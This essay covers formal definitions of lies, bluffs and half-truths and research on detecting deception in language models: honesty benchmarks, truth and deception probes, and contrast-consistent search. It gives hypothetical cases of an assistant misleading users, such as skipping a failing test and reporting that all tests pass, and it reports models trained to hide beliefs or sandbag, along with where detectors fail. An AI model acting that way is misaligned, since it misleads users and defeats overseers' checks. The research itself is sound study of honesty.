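### The agent's terms and the reporter's

Suppose bug 41 and bug 67 are two tickets for the same bug. The report "the assistant believes that bug 41 is fixed" can describe the belief in the assistant's terms or in the reporter's. A *de dicto* report uses the assistant's terms and keeps the name inside the that-clause. A *de re* report uses the reporter's name for the bug and puts it outside the clause, as in "bug 41 is such that the assistant believes that it is fixed". Because the name is outside the clause, the reporter can replace "bug 41" with "bug 67" without changing whether the report is true.

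Many philosophers use this distinction to answer an older version of the argument about Plato. They accept that Plato believed of Hesperus that it was visible in the evening, and that he therefore believed this of Phosphorus, which is the same planet. But they deny it follows that Plato believed that Phosphorus was visible in the evening. Lederman's version avoids this reply because it never moves a name out of the that-clause.

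An agent's use of a general term can also differ from the reporter's. In another example from Tancredi and Sharvit, Hal thinks that "prime" applies to numbers that are one less than a cube. He calculates that 26 is 3³ − 1 and calls it prime, though he also knows that it has four factors. We can say, "Hal believes that 26 is prime, but he doesn't believe that it is *prime*." The sentence isn't contradictory, because "prime" first has Hal's meaning and then ours. On the possible-worlds account, the sentence could be true only if Hal believed something impossible, and he would then believe everything.

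### Beliefs that the reporter can infer

Tancredi and Sharvit explain the examples of Mary and Hal by dropping the assumption that a that-clause must identify something the agent believes. On their analysis, "a believes that p" is true for a reporter if the reporter can infer p by hypothetically accepting one or more of a's beliefs. The reporter can also use premises of their own.

| Report | From Mary's beliefs | From the reporter's beliefs |
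|---|---|---|
| Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Mary believes that 2 + 2 = 7 | 2 + 2 = 1 + 4, and 1 + 4 = 7 | none |

In the report about 5, the reporter uses "5" in their own sense, as in a *de re* report. In the report about 7, every term has Mary's sense.

Without limits on these inferences, the reporter's own mathematical knowledge would count as Mary's. Tancredi and Sharvit therefore require that p not follow from the reporter's premises alone. They also restrict those premises to the form "whatever is true of this is true of that", and use a single rule to apply them. Inference here means deriving one formula from another by that rule, not truth in all the same worlds, so an agent with an impossible belief doesn't automatically believe everything. Unlike the possible-worlds account, they also don't pool all of the agent's beliefs.

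Two assessors with different information can therefore disagree about what an agent believes, even if they have the same evidence about its internal state. An assessor who knows that bugs 41 and 67 are the same bug can infer "bug 41 is fixed" from the assistant's belief that bug 67 is fixed, so for that assessor the assistant believes what it asserted. An assessor who doesn't know this can't make the inference.

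The more informed assessor may still want to call the assistant dishonest. If the assistant's internal state represents "bug 41 is fixed" as false, it contradicted its own view of the ticket when it wrote that sentence, and another of its beliefs matched the words only by luck. The assessor needs a report in the assistant's own terms to judge its honesty, but a report in the assessor's terms is enough to judge whether the assistant is right about the code.

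## Lies, bluffs and honest errors defined with an assertion operator

We judge whether an assistant is honest by comparing what it asserts with what it believes, and whether it is right by comparing what it asserts with the facts. If the assistant has asserted that the bug is fixed, written Af, the two comparisons give six cases.

| | Bf: believes it | B¬f: disbelieves it | ¬Bf ∧ ¬B¬f: has no view |
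|---|---|---|---|
| f is true | truthful and accurate | lie that happens to be true | bluff |
| f is false | honest error | lie | bluff |

Axiom D makes the columns mutually exclusive by ruling out belief in both f and ¬f, which would let an assistant lie and tell the truth in the same assertion. The honesty formula, ∀p(Ap → Bp), allows assertions only in the Bf column, so it permits honest errors but forbids bluffs, even correct ones.

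People disagree about whether a true statement can be a lie. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch imagines a liar who discovers that the statement was true and says, with some justification, "so I was not really lying". Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, side with Augustine, who judged liars by what they had in mind and not by the facts. Caminada's simplest definition of a lie, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, requires the speaker to *know* that the statement is false. Knowledge implies truth, so this definition excludes lies that happen to be true, but replacing knowledge (K) with belief (B) allows them.

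Van Ditmarsch defines a bluff as asserting p while believing neither p nor its negation, or Ap ∧ ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬p. Sakama and colleagues use the same formula to define bullshit, a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Their example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who tells clients to buy shares without having any view on whether they should. Frankfurt considers indifference to the truth the essence of bullshit, but the formula does not capture it. An assistant that describes a file it never opened satisfies the formula whether it ignored whether the description was true or made its best guess.

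Adding "I believe that" to a statement can turn a bluff into a lie. Suppose the assistant has no view on whether the bug is fixed and satisfies negative introspection (axiom 5). It is bluffing if it writes "the bug is fixed", but lying if it writes "I believe that the bug is fixed", because it believes that it lacks this belief. Van Ditmarsch prefers to call both statements bluffs, and so removes the speaker's own outermost belief operator from a statement before classifying it. An assistant without negative introspection might also have no view about its own beliefs, and then both statements are bluffs even without this step.

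### How a lie changes the hearer's beliefs

Dynamic epistemic logic treats an announcement as an operation that turns one possible-worlds model into another. Van Ditmarsch uses it to model one agent lying to another, leaving aside the liar's intentions. Let B again stand for the assistant's beliefs and U for the user's. The assistant can announce f in three ways, each with its own precondition:

- truthfully, if Bf
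- as a lie, if B¬f
- as a bluff, if ¬(Bf ∨ B¬f)

All three have the same effect. The assistant considers the same worlds possible as before, while the user takes the announcement to be truthful and so discards every world where the assistant does not believe f.

For example, suppose f is true at w₁ and false at w₂, the actual world. The assistant has checked the code, so at each world it considers only that world possible. The user hasn't checked, so they consider both worlds possible. When the assistant announces f, the user keeps only w₁, because the assistant believes f there but not at w₂.

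| At w₂ | Before the lie | After the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds open for the assistant | w₂ | w₂ |
| Worlds open for the user | w₁, w₂ | w₁ |
| B¬f: the assistant disbelieves f | true | true |
| Uf: the user believes f | false | true |
| UBf: the user believes that the assistant believes f | false | true |
| BUf: the assistant believes that the user believes f | false | true |

The user now has one false belief about the bug and another about the assistant. The assistant still disbelieves f and now also believes that the user is wrong. If w₁ had been the actual world, the same operation would have been a truthful announcement.

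Two equivalences summarise the difference between speaker and hearer. Write [lie]p for "after the assistant lies that f, p is true" and [truth]p for the same claim about a truthful announcement:

[lie]Up ↔ (B¬f → U[truth]p)

[lie]Bp ↔ (B¬f → B[lie]p)

The user reasons as if the announcement were truthful, while the assistant reasons from the fact that it lied. Van Ditmarsch uses equivalences like these to rewrite every formula about announcements as a formula about beliefs alone, which yields a complete proof system.

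Treating the lie as a false public announcement that the assistant believes f would leave the assistant believing everything. In this logic everyone, including the assistant, accepts a public announcement, so the assistant would discard w₂, its only open world.

Under this definition, the user trusts the assistant's sincerity but not its competence. Suppose we add a world w₃, where the bug remains but the assistant believes it is fixed. If the user considers w₃ possible along with w₁ and w₂, the announcement does not eliminate it, because the assistant believes f there. The user then believes that the assistant believes f, but still has no view on f itself. The lie convinces the user of f only if the user has already ruled out an honest error.

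### When the hearer already disbelieves the claim

Now suppose the user has seen the tests fail and believes both that the bug remains and that the assistant knows this, so only w₂ is open for the user. The assistant's announcement removes w₂ and leaves no open worlds, so the user believes every proposition, including that the bug is fixed and that it isn't. This violates axiom D. A user who had also left w₃ open would keep that world and conclude that the assistant had made a mistake.

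Van Ditmarsch illustrates the problem with a riddle. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered natural number, and both know that their numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says "I know your number", which at this stage could be true only if she had 0. Bill knows that she has 2 or 4, so he can't believe her, and on the simple definition his beliefs become inconsistent. If his number were 1, he would believe her and wrongly conclude that she had 0.

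One way to avoid the inconsistency is to let hearers ignore announcements that contradict their beliefs. Bill then still thinks Anne could have either 2 or 4, although van Ditmarsch notes that Bill has some reason to suspect 2. If Anne had 4, she would have known that Bill had 3 or 5 and could not believe her, but with 2 she could hope that he had 1 and would believe her. However, hearers who always ignore such announcements can never learn from others that they are wrong.

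Plausibility orderings offer a better repair. The hearer ranks truth-telling as the most plausible explanation of an announcement, bluffing as less plausible and lying as the least plausible. After an announcement, the hearer ranks worlds by this order first and uses the earlier ranking of worlds only to break ties. Suppose the user considers w₁ and w₂ possible but finds w₂ more plausible, and so disbelieves f. If the assistant announces f, it is telling the truth at w₁ and lying at w₂, so w₁ becomes the most plausible world and the user consistently believes f. Because w₂ stays in the model, later evidence can make it the most plausible world again. If the model also includes w₃, the assistant is truthful at both w₁ and w₃, and the user's earlier ranking of those two worlds determines whether the user believes f or concludes that the assistant is mistaken.

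Under this repair, the user is as trusting after nine exposed lies as before the first, and van Ditmarsch leaves the memory of past lies to future work. The logic also assumes introspection, which implies that speakers always know whether they are lying, but a language model with Af ∧ B¬f may have no belief about the mismatch.

### True lies

In another version of the riddle, Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill lies that he knows hers. Anne infers that Bill has 1, because he could then have concluded from her statement that she didn't have 0. She announces that she knows his number, which is an honest error. She couldn't have believed Bill if she had 4, so Bill learns from her announcement that she has 2, and his lie becomes true.

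In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018) study false statements that become true as soon as the hearer believes them. They leave the speaker out of the model, so they call any false announcement a lie, whatever the speaker believes. Their main example has the form "p, or you believe p". With f for p and the user as the hearer, this becomes f ∨ Uf, "the bug is fixed, or you believe that it is".

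1. Suppose the bug is not fixed and the user has no view. Both halves of the statement are false.
2. The user has perfect introspection, so Uf is also false in every world that the user leaves open. The statement is therefore true only in those open worlds where f is true.
3. The user accepts the statement and discards the other worlds. Only worlds where f is true remain, so Uf is now true.
4. The statement f ∨ Uf is therefore true, although the bug is still there.

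By contrast, "the bug is fixed and you believe it" can't become true in this way unless the bug is fixed. "You believe that the bug is fixed" fails because a user with perfect introspection can tell that it is false, and accepting it would leave them with no open worlds. A true lie is the reverse of the second-person Moore sentence, "the bug is fixed and you don't believe it", which can be true until the hearer believes it.

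A statement can be self-fulfilling even when its content plays no part in making it true. According to Chinese legend, the general Sun Bin carved "Pang Juan dies under this tree" on a tree, and his rival Pang Juan died there after lighting a torch to read it. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that the torch revealed his position, so any other carving would have had the same result. Because an announcement can change the truth value of what it says, the table at the start of this section needs a fixed time of evaluation, most naturally the moment just before the announcement.

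### Sincerity by definition or public commitment

Some standards for communication between programs rule out lying by definition. FIPA-ACL, a message language from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, includes sincerity in its definition of informing. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions: an agent may inform another that p only if it believes p and does not believe that the other already believes, disbelieves or is uncertain about p. The message is intended to make the receiver believe p.

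If A meant "informs" in this sense, Ap → Bp would be true by definition and Af ∧ B¬f would be a contradiction. An assistant that wrote "the bug is fixed" while disbelieving it would have broken the rules of the language, but the formulas could not record the assertion. Sakama and colleagues quote the objection that such a language is unsuitable for electronic commerce or negotiation, where nobody can assume sincerity. Icard and colleagues also mention a 1998 complaint that outsiders cannot verify a condition on private mental states.

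Those difficulties led other researchers to define messages by the social commitments they create. On this view, an agent that asserts f publicly commits itself to f, and others can hold it accountable if f is false. The commitment exists whatever the agent believes, so an observer can establish it from the messages alone. The operator A records only what the assistant said, so it is closer to this view than to FIPA's. But a liar and a speaker who makes an honest error both commit themselves to a falsehood, so we still need B to tell them apart. For a language model, it is also unclear whether the system or the company that runs it would be responsible for the commitment.

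### Moral verdicts on the same lie

Icard and colleagues build a formal system that classifies statements and then judges them by several moral theories. Each statement is a formula utter(X, Y, N, φ(σ)), where X is the speaker, Y the addressee, N the round of the conversation, φ the type of speech act and σ the content. The system compares σ with two lists, one of what the speaker believes and one of what is true. It also has causal rules for working out what the speaker expects to happen next and what would actually happen.

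Their main case is a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Falangists in the Spanish Civil War ask their prisoner Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house, but Ramon is at the cemetery. Pablo first says "Madrid", which is both a lie and false. He then says "the cemetery", which is a lie that happens to be true, and the Falangists find and kill Ramon.

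| Theory | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute duties not to lie and not to enable killing | forbidden | forbidden |
| Honesty as a default duty, with an exception for murderers | permitted | permitted |
| Honesty as a default duty, with an exception when the truth would do more harm | permitted | permitted |
| Best expected consequences | permitted, together with an attempt to escape | forbidden |
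| Best actual consequences | permitted | forbidden |

Pablo's honest answer would have been an error, and it would have sent the Falangists to the wrong place.

In one variant, the Falangists actually find "Madrid" credible, which gives Pablo time to escape. Both theories with exceptions still permit either lie, but "Madrid" has better expected consequences because it should save both men. In the other variant, the questioner is a good friend with a private motive for killing Ramon. The exception for murderers no longer applies, so the theory that relies on it forbids Pablo to say "the cemetery", while the theory that compares harms still permits it. Icard and colleagues change only the facts in each variant and keep the rules the same. This shows which assumptions the theories' verdicts depend on, but not which theory is right. The verdicts on consequences also depend on values the researchers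 chose, −4 for a killing and −3 for a lesser harm.

The system treats anything missing from the speaker's list of beliefs as something the speaker believes to be false. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot represent a speaker with no view. It would classify the assistant's guess about an unopened file as a lie.

### Intent to deceive

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* lists four conditions for lying under the traditional definition: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. The formula Ap ∧ B¬p has no term for intention. Sakama and colleagues add an operator for it, written here as I and read as "the assistant intends that".

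| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lie | Ap ∧ B¬p ∧ IUp |
| Lie about one's own belief | Ap ∧ B¬p ∧ IUBp |
| Bullshit | Ap ∧ ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬p |
| Intentional bullshit | Ap ∧ ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬p ∧ IUp |
| Withholding information | ¬Ap ∧ Bp ∧ I¬Up |

The formula for lying about one's own belief covers the case of a crime boss who has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent. The boss tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. He can't hope that the agent will believe this, but he wants the agent to believe that the boss believes it.

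*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviewed several formal definitions of lying and judged the one from Sakama and colleagues the first to meet all the paper's conditions. A drawback of their definition is that its communication operator, unlike A, is closed under consequence. If the assistant that guesses at two incompatible causes of a crash intends the user to believe both guesses, each guess is intentional bullshit, but their logic counts the conjunction as a lie.

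Their earlier paper, *A Logical Account of Lying* (2010), treated both deception and bullshit as weak forms of dishonesty. By 2014 they distinguished deception from all the terms in the table because "deceive" is a success verb. A liar whom nobody believes has deceived no one. Deceiving someone means causing them to hold a false belief, so a formula for deception has to express cause and effect as well as beliefs and intentions. Sakama and Caminada have formalised deception by action and by omission in a separate logic of action.

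### Misleading by selective truth or presupposition

An assistant can mislead without asserting anything it disbelieves. Sakama and colleagues give the example of John, who tells his girlfriend Mary that he has a permanent job, hoping she will infer that his income is secure and marry him. He doesn't mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. They call this a half-truth. By their definition, the speaker believes and asserts p, expects the hearer to infer q from it, believes q is false but doesn't say so, and intends the hearer to believe q. A coding assistant does the same if it skips the test it expects to fail and then writes "every test I ran passes" so that the user will think the bug is fixed.

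*Lying, deception, and related concepts* argues that all reasonable definitions of lying require an insincere statement. The assistant's statement is sincere and satisfies ∀p(Ap → Bp). Sakama and colleagues consider half-truths the mildest form of dishonesty and advise agents to prefer them to lying, bullshit and withholding. That ranking makes sense if we count false or unsupported statements, but it makes less sense for a user who ends up with the same false belief either way and will find nothing false in the transcript.

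Van Ditmarsch argues that agents who share a protocol can lie by failing to act, contrary to the philosophical view that an omission is never a lie. If the assistant has agreed to report every failing test, a summary that mentions none conveys that none failed.

Misleading presuppositions are harder to catch. Suppose the assistant believes ¬f, that the bug is not fixed, but tells a manager, "The reviewer doesn't know that the bug is fixed." The manager will conclude that the bug is fixed. But the assistant has asserted only ¬Kf, where K stands for the reviewer's knowledge. Since nobody can know a falsehood, ¬Kf follows from ¬f. If the assistant draws that inference, A¬Kf counts as truthful, and if the bug is still there, it also counts as accurate.

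To detect this, we could keep a second record, P, of what the assistant presupposes, and extend the formula for honesty to ∀p((Ap ∨ Pp) → Bp). The assistant then fails the test, because Pf is true and Bf is false. But deciding what belongs in P requires judgement, because verbs such as "know" and "discover" do not carry their presuppositions in every context.

### Assertion in a fictional role

Van Ditmarsch's title comes from a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm in which a crab chases a hare and a cow climbs onto a roof. He calls these claims obvious lies that nobody believes. Sakama and colleagues don't count an obviously false joke or metaphor as a lie, because the speaker doesn't intend anyone to believe it. By the same reasoning, the fairy tale's claims aren't lies either.

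Intention doesn't solve the whole problem, though. Suppose a user asks a language model for a story, and a character in it gives a population figure for a real town. The model has no view on whether the figure is correct. It doesn't intend anyone to believe the figure, so it hasn't lied. But the basic formula for bullshit doesn't include intention, so if the sentence counts as an assertion, the model has bullshitted. It seems better to say that the model hasn't asserted the sentence. A commitment account supports this, because a storyteller doesn't commit to defending what the characters say.

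The boundary is less clear when a model plays a role in a working conversation. A company might give its assistant a human name and an invented career, and the assistant might mention "my ten years as an engineer". A user who knows about the role can treat this as part of the performance, but one who doesn't will take it as a reason to trust the assistant's advice. If the assistant, still in character, says that the bug in the user's real code is fixed, the user will rely on that statement even if they know the engineer is fictional. So it is reasonable to record Af for the claim about the code and leave out what the character says about its career, at least when the user knows about the role.

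## Measuring a language model's beliefs apart from its statements

An assessor has to know whether the assistant believed "the bug is fixed" to decide whether saying it was a lie or an honest error. The transcript shows only that the assistant asserted it (Af), so its belief (B) has to be measured separately, by a method whose result can differ from what the assistant said.

Suppose the measurement gives every sentence a score from 0 to 1. The assessor could count Bf as true if "the bug is fixed" scores above 0.9, count B¬f as true if "the bug is not fixed" does, and record no view if neither does. The assessor would then need to test axiom D, which rules out contradictory beliefs, because a poor measurement may score both sentences above 0.9. Researchers take such scores either from what the model writes in other circumstances or from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as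 it processes text.

### Asking again without pressure

A liar usually has a reason to lie, so the simplest way to find out what a model believes is to remove the reason and ask again. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a test of 1,500 examples. In one example, reproduced in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the model plays a customer service representative who has to protect Apple's image. A customer asks whether third-party investigations linked Apple to forced labour in Xinjiang, and insists on a yes or no. The evaluation has four steps.

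1. The model answers under pressure. This answer is its statement.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. A second language model works out what each answer implies about the proposition. Evasive answers imply nothing.
4. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A program compares the belief with the statement, which measures honesty, and with the facts, which measures accuracy.

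The later *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of about 45% for Meta's Code World Model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by altering its activations while it wrote. The original study tested 30 models, which their developers have since replaced. The share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), and a test that only checked answers against the facts would have missed the lower honesty.

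The scores depend on how one counts evasion. Ren and colleagues' main score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so a model can raise it by evading the question. The report on the Code World Model describes its score as the share of honest responses, which evasion lowers. By that stricter measure, no model shown in Ren and colleagues' 2025 study was honest in more than 46% of cases.

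MASK also doesn't count bluffs as lies. If the model's neutral answers disagree, the evaluation records "no belief" rather than a lie, even if the model made a confident claim under pressure. The benchmark therefore tests only for Ap ∧ B¬p, not for every breach of the honesty formula. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), one of MASK's six kinds of example has no belief questions, because the system prompt privately gives the model the relevant facts. The evaluation then assumes that the model believes its instructions.

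The main objection to the method is that a neutral answer is still an assertion. It may reflect what people commonly say or what the assistant was trained to say, and a model that also lies under neutral questioning would look honest. Ren and colleagues stepped outside the role and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answer had been a lie, and its reply agreed with their label in 83.6% of cases. This offers some reassurance, but the reply is also an assertion, so the same objection applies to it.

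Questioning a model repeatedly can fail to reveal what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model to assume that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. It says that it has no information when asked directly, but when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French for the user, it writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. Repeated neutral questions would reveal no view on the user's gender, although the translation relies on one.

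### Probes trained on labelled statements

A probe is a small classifier that extracts one piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers build truth probes to classify statements as true or false from those activations.

1. Collect simple statements, such as "Paris is in France", and label them true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually at the last word. These form a list of numbers, h.
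3. Find weights w and a constant b such that σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Freeze w and b, and apply the formula to new statements.

The labels record whether each statement is true, not whether the model believes it. The method assumes that the model's beliefs match the facts for elementary statements, and that the probe's weights will still track belief where the two differ. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

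*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth probe to Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 models fine-tuned from that model. The probe scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements. But with the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, it detected only half of the cases it should have in the median model.

The probe could be responding to the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this for some well-known probes by training a classifier on short word sequences alone. On most of the datasets, the classifier did little better than guessing. One transfer test trained it on statements about cities and tested it on negated Spanish translations. It scored 0.50, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two sizes of Llama 2, so wording doesn't explain that result. But a model also has information about which claims people often make, and a probe might detect that instead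 of what the model takes to be true.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes against rival explanations of this kind in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They told three models to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer who holds that the sun goes round the earth. Each probe had to rank the ordinary assistant's answers above the character's. In the easier condition, each answer came after the instructions that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting which instructions the model had received. In the harder condition, both answers came after the character's instructions.

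Three further tests set truth against one rival at a time:

- Likelihood. The prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a rule that rewards wrong answers, so a false answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- The character's belief. The instructions describe a character who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance. The instructions ask for an answer in square brackets, and only the false answer has them.

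The table gives some of the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Own instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Statements after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
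| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The most damaging scores are in the compliance column, where values near zero mean that the probes ranked the false answer above the true one almost every time because it followed the formatting rule. To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the instructions require the wrong answer, so that neither compliance nor likelihood could serve as a proxy for truth. They say that its perfect scores on the three tests are not very surprising. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

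Another limit is that even the best score in the table cannot show whether a probe detects what the model believes, what is true or what the assistant would normally say. Von Klinski and colleagues define the model's "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant says consistently in five samples when it has no incentive to lie, and they discard every question that the assistant gets wrong. On the remaining questions all three are the same, so a probe for any of them would get a perfect score.

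A probe may also track the answer the model is about to give. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B after its first answer, froze it, and tracked its reading after the user's next message. The reading moved with whichever answer the model settled on. The probe may have registered a change in the model's belief, but a probe that only predicted the model's output would have behaved the same way.

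*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two ways of training probes to detect the truth in a model's activations. When a model complies and answers truthfully, its output matches the truth, so a probe trained only on such cases can learn to detect either one. Probes trained this way scored near zero when the model answered falsely, as expected if they had learned to detect the output. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive cases scored 1.000 at the same layer. The activations therefore encoded the truth even when the model answered falsely, but the first probes had learned a different feature.

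A truth probe might also be tracking what the author of a text would say. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used a second probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods nobody believed. This probe was almost at right angles to the truth probe, so the model seems to represent the era's opinions separately from the truth. The paper acknowledges that its truth probe may still track coherence or likelihood.

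### Probes for strategic deception

A deception probe is designed to detect a mismatch between statement and belief, rather than to measure belief itself. If the assistant asserts f and the probe correctly classifies the assertion as a lie, the assessor can infer B¬f. If the probe correctly classifies it as not a lie, the assessor can't infer Bf, because the assistant may have no belief about f.

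In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes on statements that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest. They reported that the probes flagged at least 96% of deceptive responses and only 1% of honest ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses caught to 73.2%.

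Their own study compares four detectors. The first is a language model that judges the transcript, including the written reasoning that many models produce before answering. The second is a probe like Goldowsky-Dill's. The third is a probe that reads the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?". For the fourth, the model is asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie, and the detector checks the probabilities of its answers for a pattern.

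Cooney and colleagues first instructed 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. All four detectors did better on more capable models. For the second test, they used 13 models they had trained to hide something, including the one that assumes its user is female. Since a model might learn to recite a falsehood without believing the opposite, they kept only transcripts whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether some of the beliefs carried over to new tasks. One version of the gender model showed the expected assumption in 78% of new cases, and models that deliberately did badly at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems.

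The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers. Chance is 0.50.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that reads the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but Cooney and colleagues had selected these transcripts because the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave that judge an advantage. They conclude that current detectors can't support claims such as "the model does not believe that it has this goal" with 95% confidence, though the detectors may still be useful alongside other evidence.

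Such failures may occur because the probes respond to the instruction to deceive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. They think the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the falsity of particular claims. A single all-purpose probe improved the score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108.

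*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that the representations of different types of deception overlap less as models grow. It also considers the possibility that probes detect only a correlate of deception, such as how uncertain the model is about its next word. *Telling FIBS* (2026), however, reports that more flexible probes, trained on a wider range of falsehoods, can detect sabotage and deception that the model never mentions in its reasoning. It acknowledges that earlier comparisons between probes and judges that read only the text had mixed results.

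### Contrast-consistent search

All these probes depend on labels, and people can't label statements whose truth they don't know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It searches the activations for a direction on which a statement and its negation get complementary values.

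1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Call the results x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Record the model's activations for both.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This removes the obvious difference between the two sets, which is the last word.
4. Turn each result into a probability, p⁺ or p⁻, with a formula of the form σ(θ·h + b).
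5. Adjust θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is small if at least one of them is close to 0. Both terms are necessary, as the last two rows of this table show.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
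| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which counts as "yes" if high values stand for truth. The loss can't determine whether they do, because a perfectly consistent direction has the same loss when reversed. Burns and colleagues report the better of the two labellings and suggest using conjunctions to tell them apart.

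The second row describes a model with no view, a case the method penalises. The search therefore favours a direction according to which the model has an opinion on every question, so the method is poorly suited to finding bluffs.

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six models. Across ten datasets and five of those models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions before each new one. This had little effect on most of the models' answers, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on UnifiedQA went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which is evidence that it wasn't just reading the model's output.

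The probe might still be detecting something other than belief, because any feature that divides questions in two can give zero loss on every question. For example, the probe could assign probabilities of p⁺ = 1 to "yes" and p⁻ = 0 to "no" when most people would answer yes, and the reverse when they wouldn't. It could do the same with what the author of the text would answer. A linear probe can use only features that the activations encode along a direction, but both of these are plausible candidates.

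Later work raised similar doubts. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) points to evidence that the method's results come mostly from the contrasting pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning, and that the consistency term may not matter much. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that after the third step removes the most prominent difference between the pairs, the next most prominent difference is not necessarily knowledge.

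### Four conditions for a belief representation

Because so many features can imitate belief, we need criteria for identifying real belief. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024).

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be well informed.
- Coherence: its values for logically related sentences fit together, as when the values for p and ¬p add up to 1.
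- Uniformity: the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the representation influences what the model does.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone isn't enough, and that coherence alone isn't either, because many structures in a large network will be roughly coherent. Uniformity comes in degrees, and a high degree would let researchers read beliefs in areas where they have no labels. A perfectly coherent model would be logically omniscient, because it would give every logical truth a probability of 1, so we should expect real models to be only approximately coherent.

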